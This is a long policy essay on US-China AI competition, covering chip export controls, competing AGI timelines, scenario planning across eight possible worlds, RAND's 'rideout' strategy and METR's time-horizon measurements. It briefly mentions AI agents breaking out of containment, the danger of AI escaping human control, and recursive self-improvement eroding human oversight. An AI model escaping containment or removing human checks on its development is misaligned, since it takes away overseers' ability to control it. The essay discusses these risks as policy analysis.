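On this view, a large Chinese data center is alarming even if it has power but no chips, because it would show how quickly China could expand if Washington relaxed its chip controls or smugglers got past them. Buchanan and Collins report that China produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has, in some months, added over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity. By comparison, Anthropic had estimated that all American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028. Buchanan and Collins write that China's "devastating disadvantage" is that it can't make advanced chips in large quantities.

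A weakness of this way of reading the evidence is that it supports tighter controls whether Chinese models stay close or fall behind. If they stay close, that is taken to show that the loopholes matter, and if they fall behind, that the controls work. The size of the gap between models therefore hardly tests Anthropic's position, although it gets most of the attention. A surge in Huawei's production would count against that position.

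Holders of this view think it reckless to wait for proof that a lead is decisive, because by the time anyone had that proof, the chips that produced the lead would already be running. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another 2026 essay, Amodei writes that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in the years it can take Congress to pass a law. He also expects the critical period to fall within the next several years, while China is still behind in making chips.

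Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has an even shorter timeline. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year without a slowdown. He argued that China could steal it while it was still improving, and that American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

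In January, however, Amodei wrote that much stronger regulation at home would require better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". He can consistently demand less evidence for chip controls, which he called simple and mostly effective, if they have few drawbacks, but Marcus would not agree that they do.

### Racing, agreement and sabotage

People who believe that AGI is near and a lead could be decisive recommend very different policies. Aschenbrenner wanted to build as fast as possible. In its May paper, Anthropic asked the government to tighten the controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad, although it rejected the word "race" for implying a finish line. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei gave another reason for wanting a wide lead. He feared that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward.

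By September he wanted American companies to use some of that lead to work on safety. Under his plan, as summarized in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will pass them. The plan therefore depends on the size of the lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the true American advantage is about nine times as much computing power, not a few months of research, so the country has room to slow down.

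In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks no American lead is long enough. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks the United States should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks the work needs many years, which would require China's consent.

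Amodei has moved some way toward that position. In late November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. On December 6 he said he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low" but believed the United States should try.

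Amodei's own proposals may make agreement harder. His September essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib would use the threat of throttling to bargain for limits on both sides, whereas Anthropic's purpose is to keep the lead.

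In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Two months earlier, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". The three argued that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and could go as far as bombing data centers. They thought this threat already existed, because data centers are hard to defend, and wanted governments to make deterrence more stable by communicating clearly and building data centers away from cities. They also favored controls on chips and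 more US chip manufacturing.

Deterring a rival by threatening to attack its data centers depends on what each side believes about AGI. A government that thinks AGI is decades away has no reason to risk a war over a data center, so its threat is not credible. A government that thinks AGI is near might attack a project that was never close to building it. As in RAND's model, the threat also fails to deter if neither side can see what the other is building.

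The proposal conflicts with Anthropic's view that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that trying to gain such an advantage would provoke an attack. Bauschard raises the same possibility, citing a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Both deterrence and provocation are possible. China would have the strongest reason to act before the lead is complete if it expected the lead to be permanent.

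### Whether every step has to hold

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, calls Amodei's case against China "an incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. Bauschard argues that Amodei moves from a Chinese lead to Chinese military domination without saying which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. Even with better models, someone still has to find the minerals, run the factories that build drones, train the soldiers and move the equipment.

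Arithmetic supports the objection, because an argument can sound convincing at every step and still reach a conclusion that is probably false. If the four steps are independent and each is 80 percent likely, the whole argument is only 41 percent likely to hold. At 50 percent each, the figure is 6 percent.

Its defenders can answer that the steps are not independent. If AI keeps improving, it is more likely to automate research, and if it automates research, the gains are more likely to compound. If the first step is 80 percent likely and each later step is 95 percent likely given those before it, the total is 69 percent. But this answer is much stronger for the middle steps than for the last one, because automated research would not by itself produce drone factories or make submarines visible. If the last step were only 50 percent likely, the total would fall to 36 percent.

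Amodei also argues that even if several countries had powerful AI and none could defeat the others, each could use it to repress its own people. This danger is serious, but it is different from a rival gaining a decisive advantage over the United States, so an estimate of the threat should count it separately.

His remaining answer is that the stakes justify acting on a modest probability. The threshold for action described earlier supports this when a measure's burden is small compared with the damage it could prevent. The same reasoning applies equally to the danger that AI escapes human control, which is a reason to slow down. Since September Amodei has accepted both arguments, so he has to weigh the chance that China gets ahead against the chance that an American company builds something it cannot control.

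## The view that AGI is distant or the wrong measure

Critics of Amodei's argument reject different parts of it. Some think AGI is not close. Others accept that very capable AI may come soon but expect it to spread slowly, so that a country's power will depend on how well it uses AI. Still others think the term AGI is too vague to plan around.

These positions change estimates of the threat in different ways. Someone who thinks AGI is far off gives a lower probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2030. Someone who expects slow diffusion mainly gives a lower probability that a lead would be decisive. Someone who finds the term too vague doubts that anyone can give a meaningful probability for AGI.

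### AGI is not close

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who measured the AI race by market share, rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. In the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he wrote on X that this idea had been a harmful distraction "and now effectively proven wrong". Forecasts of AGI by 2027 depended on very fast progress, but GPT-5 was only an incremental improvement on OpenAI's previous models.

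Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, replied that GPT-5 was a very large improvement on GPT-4, but that the improvement seemed small because OpenAI had released several models in between. He thought Krishnan's remark was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but not if it meant within the next several years.

One disappointing model could not prove much about whether AGI is near. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of AGI within five years at 40 percent, and thinks a release as modest as GPT-5 is half as likely if AGI is that close as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should lower the estimate to 25 percent, which is a large change but still leaves AGI within five years a serious possibility.

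David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, offered a different argument that month. According to Fortune (2025), he said that "doomer" stories had assumed one model would suddenly improve itself and leave its competitors behind, but that the leading models were instead "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and companies kept "leapfrogging each other". This is good evidence that no company had yet pulled far ahead, but poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, since several companies could reach it within months of one another.

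Like Amodei, both men had business ties to the industry. Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in Meta, Amazon, xAI and Palantir, and Krishnan as a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has campaigned against AI regulation.

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, puts the chances of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero" in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He argues that computers care about nothing, and that war depends on human judgment about goals and values, which no machine can supply. But his estimate is for a single system that exceeds people in all cognitive abilities, the strictest definition of AGI in use. A rival could also do great harm with AI that has no goals of its own, if the people using it supply them.

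### Powerful AI will spread slowly

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity as a normal technology and describe a future with far more advanced AI than today's, though readers sometimes take the title to mean that AI will remain weak. One puzzled reader, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, pointed out that Narayanan expects chief executives to leave most of their big decisions to AI.

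Narayanan and Kapoor consider the pace of change normal. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organizations then rearrange their work around them. Each step can go only so fast, and the two expect the economic effects to take decades. Narayanan's evidence includes figures from Sam Altman, which O'Reilly reports. In 2025, nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users used such models on a given day.

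In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone*, applied this argument to China. They argued that hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them in private companies, so no country can keep its methods secret for long. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones and expected the two countries to stay roughly level in inventing models. They thought the United States' real advantage was in digitization, cloud computing and workforce training, which help a country use AI.

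They therefore saw little value in export controls, which they expected to widen the gap by no more than a few months. They wrote that a lead of that size matters little "in a game of decades". Anthropic now hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would still be short on that timescale.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, provides much of the historical evidence for this view. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that all of them spread slowly. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he used that work to argue against Anthropic's paper on competition with China.

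Anthropic had written that a government could deploy a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replied that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. He also cited an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising the AI. Ding asked how long such adjustments would take across a whole army.

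Ding argues that the drawbacks of chip controls matter more if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power. China would then have time to build its own advanced chip industry and supply chains that later controls could not restrict.

He also mocks Anthropic's dates, comparing AGI to a basketball prospect who was "always two years away from being two years away". The forecasts from Amodei and Anthropic had slipped from 2026 or 2027 to 2028 in sixteen months, which is a fair reason to trust them less. Mowshowitz answers such skeptics that a person warned in 1906 of a growing risk of war between the great powers could have said in 1911 that no war had come, though one began in 1914.

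The history of electricity is a good guide to how AI might change factories, offices and most of an army, but a weaker guide to hacking, because a small team with a capable model can attack a power grid without waiting for the rest of its country to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that their essay on AGI does not analyze military AI, so it leaves out much of what a threat estimate has to cover. Ding grants "some validity" to Anthropic's fear that a Chinese company would have to share a model like Mythos with its government first. But he finds the relevant Chinese rules ambiguous and is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

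AI research may be another exception. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, it has to spread through only a few companies before progress accelerates. One of Ding's readers complained that he had dismissed this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement, in about a sentence. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic's short timeline depends on such self-improvement.

### AGI is too vague to plan around

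Narayanan and Kapoor also object to AGI as a concept. They write that the Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion and because the bomb changed world politics at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, so a government that started a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would not know when it had finished.

They find a fault in each kind of definition:

- **Effects on the world.** In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system does so depends partly on how people choose to use it, not on the system alone.
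- **Inner workings.** Some researchers want to know whether a system truly understands and reasons as people do, which is very hard to observe.
- **Test scores.** Companies can train their models to pass the tests without making them useful.

They conclude that an announcement of AGI would give officials no reason to act. Sinha (2026) argues more broadly in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the terms people use for AI misdirect public concern and derail policy.

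This is a good argument against threat estimates that depend on the word AGI, but not against estimates of particular abilities. There is a reasonably clear answer to whether a model can break into a utility's network or run a research program without people, and a government would want to know it in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They call for early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, and they point out that AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other.

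### Where the threat goes

Officials who doubted AGI continued to worry about China. The Wire China noted that the Trump administration seemed more skeptical of AGI than Biden's had been, but still described AI as a race that only one country could win. The goal of the race changed, however. Transformer reports that Sacks and Krishnan both wanted the world to run on American technology instead of China's.

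From this point of view, a strong Chinese model is ordinary competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expected such models, and thought R1 had surprised analysts only because those analysts were thinking of AI as if it were a nuclear weapon. On Krishnan's measure, GLM-5.2 would be worrying because it is cheap and anyone can download it, which could lead companies in Brazil or Indonesia to build on it. Someone with Amodei's beliefs would care much more about how close it came to the best American models.

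A skeptic can therefore still be quite worried overall. Analyst A put the chance of a decisive Chinese advantage by 2030 at 9 percent, and Analyst B put it at 0.15 percent. Suppose both think such an advantage would do 100 units of damage. Suppose they also see a 30 percent chance that Chinese AI becomes the standard in most of the world, which they think would do 20 units of damage. The expected damage from both threats together is then 15 units for A and 6.15 for B, so A is only about two and a half times as worried as B. B might also spend money on export promotion and cheaper American models instead of chip controls.

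Sacks and Krishnan drew such a conclusion about chips. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Krishnan argued that American sales would deprive Huawei of revenue, according to Axios.

Market share is hard to measure, however. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, but Axios pointed out that this would be difficult for Chinese systems. It can also be unclear whose share has grown. Ding notes that Perplexity, an American company, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That could count as a success for an American application or for a Chinese model.

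It is also not obvious how much harm a large Chinese share would do. Ding cites two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese internet infrastructure would make other governments more repressive. They compare that fear to the earlier American hope that the internet would make countries free. Their argument does not cover other dangers, such as a country's dependence on a foreign supplier that could cut it off.

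People who agree that diffusion decides national power can still disagree about who is ahead. Ding thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", partly because its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. An opinion article in Asia Times argues that China is building AI into its factories, logistics and cities, and leads in adopting industrial robots. It argues that the United States, meanwhile, could make the best models and fail to use them. Cloud computing matters more to offices and robots more to factories, and neither directly measures how much people use AI. A better measure of AI use could change these estimates more than the release of another Chinese model would.

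Lindsay sees much of the danger in officers who trust AI too much, governments that start wars expecting it to win them, and a financial crisis if investors lose faith in it. He also worries about China because of its military preparations for Taiwan.

### Responses to the AI results of 2026

In 2026 AI did several things that many skeptics had thought far away, including helping to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). In September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago he and many colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the most famous open problems in mathematics. He thought that time had come, and he objected to people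 who respond to each such result by naming a new test.

His criticism applies to anyone who based a long timeline on what AI could not do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models were less useful than they seemed because they lacked basic learning abilities. In November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030.

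Aaronson's criticism has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose predictions concern adoption. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this was not a reason to adopt their view, so they can fairly say that a brilliant model is no reason to abandon it. But then their view has to be judged on other evidence, such as how quickly AI takes over whole jobs. In May 2026 Derek Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying there was "still zero job from 2022" that AI could do from end to end.

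Narayanan has kept his position but has become clearer about what would overturn it. In 2025, in a passage that O'Reilly quotes, he did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual slow pattern, though he and Kapoor had granted in May that they could be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, he defended the normal technology framework "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He also explained why he was not worried about it.

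In September Anthropic published data on how much of its research AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He argued that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. The share of Anthropic's research at the highest level of automation was still zero. He expected people to remain essential for work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify well enough to delegate.

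He also called this human bottleneck good and necessary for keeping control, and said that "full" recursive self-improvement could break it. He wanted governments to regulate that process. The bottleneck is therefore partly a choice, and a company or government that feared losing a race might remove it. This means the normal technology view depends to some extent on rivals not believing Amodei's view.

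Ding published his criticism of Anthropic before the autumn's results. In November the philosopher Dan Williams distinguished the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). That distinction is compatible with Ding's argument, since someone can accept that AI will transform armies and economies but expect this to take decades.

Krishnan announced in June that he would leave the White House at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). His 2025 remark holds up if "imminent" meant within a year, since nobody built AGI in Amodei's sense in that time, but it is a much weaker reason to stop planning for AGI now than it was then.

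The administration he left now talks very differently. In September Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", Sinha reports. He was proposing a new name for advanced AI, so his words alone don't show that his forecast had changed. In October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized alarm about AI without solutions, but also said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

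That month the administration's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Officials no longer treat the timing of AGI as settled, though they can want such a report without expecting AGI soon.

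## The view that strategy should not rest on one forecast

Officials who have heard both Amodei and Narayanan may still not know whom to believe, but they have to write this year's budget anyway. Some former officials and researchers say the government doesn't need to choose one forecast. They want it to work out what it would do under each, start with the steps that make sense under most of them, and be ready to change course.

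Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in the summer of 2025 that transformative AI within a couple of years was "distinctly possible" and that the government had to plan on that basis. But he did not think it was certain to come even by 2030, because very smart people disagreed. He had sent colleagues *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within about two years, and asked technologists whether it was right. Some found it credible and others less so.

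### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan turned this attitude into a method with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government. *Foreign Affairs* published it in January 2026. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that every confident policy on AI depends on hidden assumptions, and they bring these into the open with three questions:

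- **Will AI reach superintelligence, or level off for a long time?** They call the second outcome "bounded and jagged". AI might be superb at math and coding but poor at judgment or physical work, and its progress would hit limits, at least for a while.
- **Will breakthroughs be easy to copy?** A rival might steal a model's parameters or distill it, or might find that it lacks the chips, data and experienced people.
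- **Is China racing to the frontier?** It might instead be spending its money on using AI, and planning to copy American advances once they appear.

Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main task for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that makes other countries uneasy |
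| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Build defenses against AI that spreads everywhere |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defenses |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and industry through a long contest |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to make AI safe and spread its benefits |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems before China spreads its own |
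| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default abroad |

China is racing in both World One and World Seven, so any difference in policy between them comes from beliefs about the technology.

In World One, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might need a second Manhattan Project. The government would have to decide whether to merge the leading laboratories, which would make them easier to guard, or keep several competing, which might get results sooner. It would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect models and data centers against theft and sabotage. It would also have reason to seek an agreement with China to slow down, though Sullivan and Feldman expect such an agreement to be fragile. If American researchers got there first, the government would have to decide whether to stop everyone else from following.

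In World Seven, secrecy achieves little because rivals soon copy whatever American companies build. The United States would still have to innovate at least as fast as China, but the two countries would mainly compete over whose systems the rest of the world adopts. Sullivan and Feldman would give more money to the Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that invests abroad, to help American companies build data centers and networks in other countries. They suggest that companies might publish safe versions of important models for anyone to use. Export controls would be less useful and, in extreme cases, might do harm.

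An official could therefore conclude from the same Chinese effort either that their own country must tightly restrict access to its best models or that it should release some of them for free.

### What the worlds have in common

Sullivan and Feldman think a few priorities hold in most of the eight worlds. The United States would need chips, data centers and the electricity to run them, as well as factories, robots, basic research, and talented people from home and abroad. It would also want to manage the risks of accidents and misuse, get other countries to adopt its systems, and work closely with allies. RAND researchers Mazarr and Agachi (2025) look for similar common ground in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, which compares six broad strategies and ends with "no-regret steps" that could begin any of them.

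Such lists are useful because a government can start building power lines without knowing when AGI will arrive. But they mostly contain measures that few people in this debate oppose. Buchanan wanted more electricity and more foreign scientists, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who put much less weight on AGI, wanted a better-trained workforce.

The disputed measures change from world to world. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten chip controls as far as possible in World One and keep them in World Five. In World Three, the controls would be close to useless if China had its own chips, but would delay China somewhat if it was catching up through theft or distillation. Marcus and Amodei could both accept all of this and still disagree about export controls, because they would disagree about which world the country is in.

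### Putting odds on the worlds

A list of possible worlds is not enough to decide how much to spend on each. Suppose Analysts A and B agree that there is a 60 percent chance that catching up is hard and a 60 percent chance that China is racing. A thinks superintelligence is 60 percent likely, and B thinks it is 5 percent likely. If the three answers are independent, A gives World One a probability of 21.6 percent and B gives it 1.8 percent.

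Suppose a measure costs 5 units and would prevent 100 units of damage, but only in World One. Only A should buy it. If good planning alone could prevent the same damage for 1 unit, both A and B should pay for it. The method is therefore most persuasive for cheap preparations. Whether to buy expensive ones still depends on the odds someone gives World One, and so on what they believe about AGI.

Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to begin with a base case, the world they consider most likely, and test each policy against it. Officials should then hedge against the most dangerous of the other worlds and have a plan ready for all eight. Hedging matters because even the most likely world may be improbable. For example, A's base case is World One, but A thinks there is a 78 percent chance of living in one of the other seven.

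Sullivan and Feldman also want intelligence agencies to revise the probabilities as they track how fast frontier AI is improving, how soon others copy each advance and how much China invests. This will be hard because, as Segal points out, the leading laboratories hold most of the knowledge of what new models can do. The agencies would therefore depend on companies with a stake in the answer. CNAS (2026) instead organizes its advice by phases, from neither country having AGI to both having it. That avoids forecasting a date, but if AGI emerged unobserved, a government might not know which phase it was in.

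The three answers also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that Beijing's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is improving and how hard it thinks catching up will be. They expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing "overnight". The American success would then have turned World Two into World One.

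### Planning for the worst

Other writers want the government to concentrate on the dangerous cases. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that national security leaders rarely get to choose what they deal with. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could see many of the trends behind these events but had not planned for the hardest forms those trends might take. Chorev and Predd say that leaders should prepare for AI whether they are "bullish or bearish" about it, because they may have to make decisions about it this decade or even during the current presidential term.

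Their history is a good argument for having plans, but it includes only surprises that happened. To know how much preparation is worthwhile, one would also have to count the disasters that governments prepared for but that never happened.

Assuming the worst also risks bringing back Amodei's conclusions without his arguments. If officials must act as though AGI is near and a lead will be decisive, it no longer matters how likely either is, and B's 5 percent leads to the same policy as A's 60. Chorev and Predd do not go that far. They call for humility in comparing strategies and readiness to adapt. A contingency plan can be held until it is needed, whereas chip controls impose burdens from the first day. CNAS (2025) recommends the less burdensome measure, contingency plans for AI risks, so that the government can move quickly if one occurs.

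It is also unclear which case is the worst, and the answer again depends on beliefs about AGI. Someone who most fears a Chinese government with the only superintelligence has a reason to hurry, but a person more afraid of an AI that nobody can control has a reason to stop.

### Riding it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that the race itself is dangerous. If governments expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, that expectation could lead to conflict whether or not it is correct. Frelinger and Mueller base their remedy on the Cold War idea of "riding out" a nuclear attack, which meant absorbing a first strike and still having enough weapons to retaliate. Once both superpowers could do this, neither had much to gain by striking first.

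Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry similarly hard to knock out, and to develop defenses against whatever new weapons a rival gets from AI. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, "regardless of the course it takes", and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. They do not offer these measures as a way to win the race or slow it down.

Frelinger and Mueller would discourage sabotage by making it less rewarding. This is nearly the opposite of mutual assured AI malfunction, which depends on data centers being easy to sabotage.

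The most serious objection comes from an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026). The reviewer points out that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself, in which case a country could survive every attack on its data centers and still fall permanently behind. The objection is sound. Resilience helps if a rival would turn its lead into a decisive advantage by attacking, but it helps much less if the rival grows richer and more capable every month until nobody can resist it. According to the reviewer, Frelinger and Mueller respond that AGI's benefits may spread gradually and that fast followers may catch up. Both are possible, but they are forecasts about how long a lead would last, so the strategy depends more on AI's course than its supporters suggest.

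The reviewer also doubts that the strategy would be "relatively low-cost", as its authors call it, because dispersing and hardening data centers takes money and engineers away from other work. RAND's broader "Freedom of Action" strategy, published in September and summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, raises the same question about cost. It compares seven approaches, from American dominance to a global moratorium and, if everything else fails, scattered settlements where some people might survive. Its main advice is to keep as many of these approaches open as possible. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that this would require the United States to spend a lot of money now. How much is worth spending depends on how likely the country is to use the options.

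RAND's plan also includes questions that Sullivan and Feldman leave out, such as how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth building and whether countries could agree to restrain themselves. Sullivan and Feldman anticipated part of this, writing that if superintelligence proved to be within reach, their first question should be replaced by whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. Adding questions makes planning harder, because each question with two possible answers doubles the number of worlds to plan for. RAND lists five main uncertainties, which would produce 32 worlds if each had two answers.

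### Choices that cannot be hedged

A government can build power plants and train scientists without deciding what it believes about AGI. That question is harder to avoid when the government is deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, because it cannot both publish them and keep them secret, and nobody can recall them once they are public.

The pace of development is almost as hard to hedge. An official who doubts that AGI is near might support a faster program as insurance, but China would see only the faster program. If the race is a coordination game, as it can be in the model by Abraham and colleagues, China would do best to accelerate too. Insurance against World One could therefore help bring it about.

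RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on a crisis exercise in which players' judgments about first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable.

Sullivan and Feldman propose asking which policies can be reversed and which would do damage if the base case turned out to be wrong. The test favors withholding models, since a company can publish next year what it keeps secret today, though in World Seven it might lose customers abroad by waiting. It also appears to favor chip controls, because Washington can lift a ban but cannot take back chips it has let China buy. In the 2025 interview, Sullivan criticized the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China as inconsistent with the administration's own aim of denying China advanced computing power. Ding would get a different result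 from the same test, because a Chinese chip industry that developed under the controls would remain after Washington lifted them.

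## How near is transformative AI?

Anyone who uses Sullivan and Feldman's method has to estimate the odds of superintelligence, and the results from 2026 give them much more evidence than they had a year earlier. Most of these results show faster progress than skeptics expected. But each measure tests only part of what AI would have to do to transform an economy or an army, so people who accept all the numbers can still disagree about how near such a transformation is.

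### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

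In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the longest would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

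A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on self-contained tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days. The model itself may finish much sooner. Most employers would want better odds, and the horizon at 80 percent reliability is shorter.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the November figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

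Doublings of task length don't always represent equal amounts of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Some early doublings were therefore easy, but this doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, when the longest time horizon was already an hour.

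Forecasters have predicted this measure fairly well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled that her best guess in January was 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure is close to her original guess, though it comes from different tasks.

METR also asked models to do tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the research group Epoch AI warns that progress there may not have sped up as it has elsewhere.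 The three measures on which Epoch found acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models on them.

### Research inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's agents do the work its researchers give them. It estimates that in October the agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

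These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the agents' improvement if researchers try harder tasks as the agents improve, but overstates it if researchers have simply learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Researchers clearly find the agents worth using, since the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used up to $23,000 worth.

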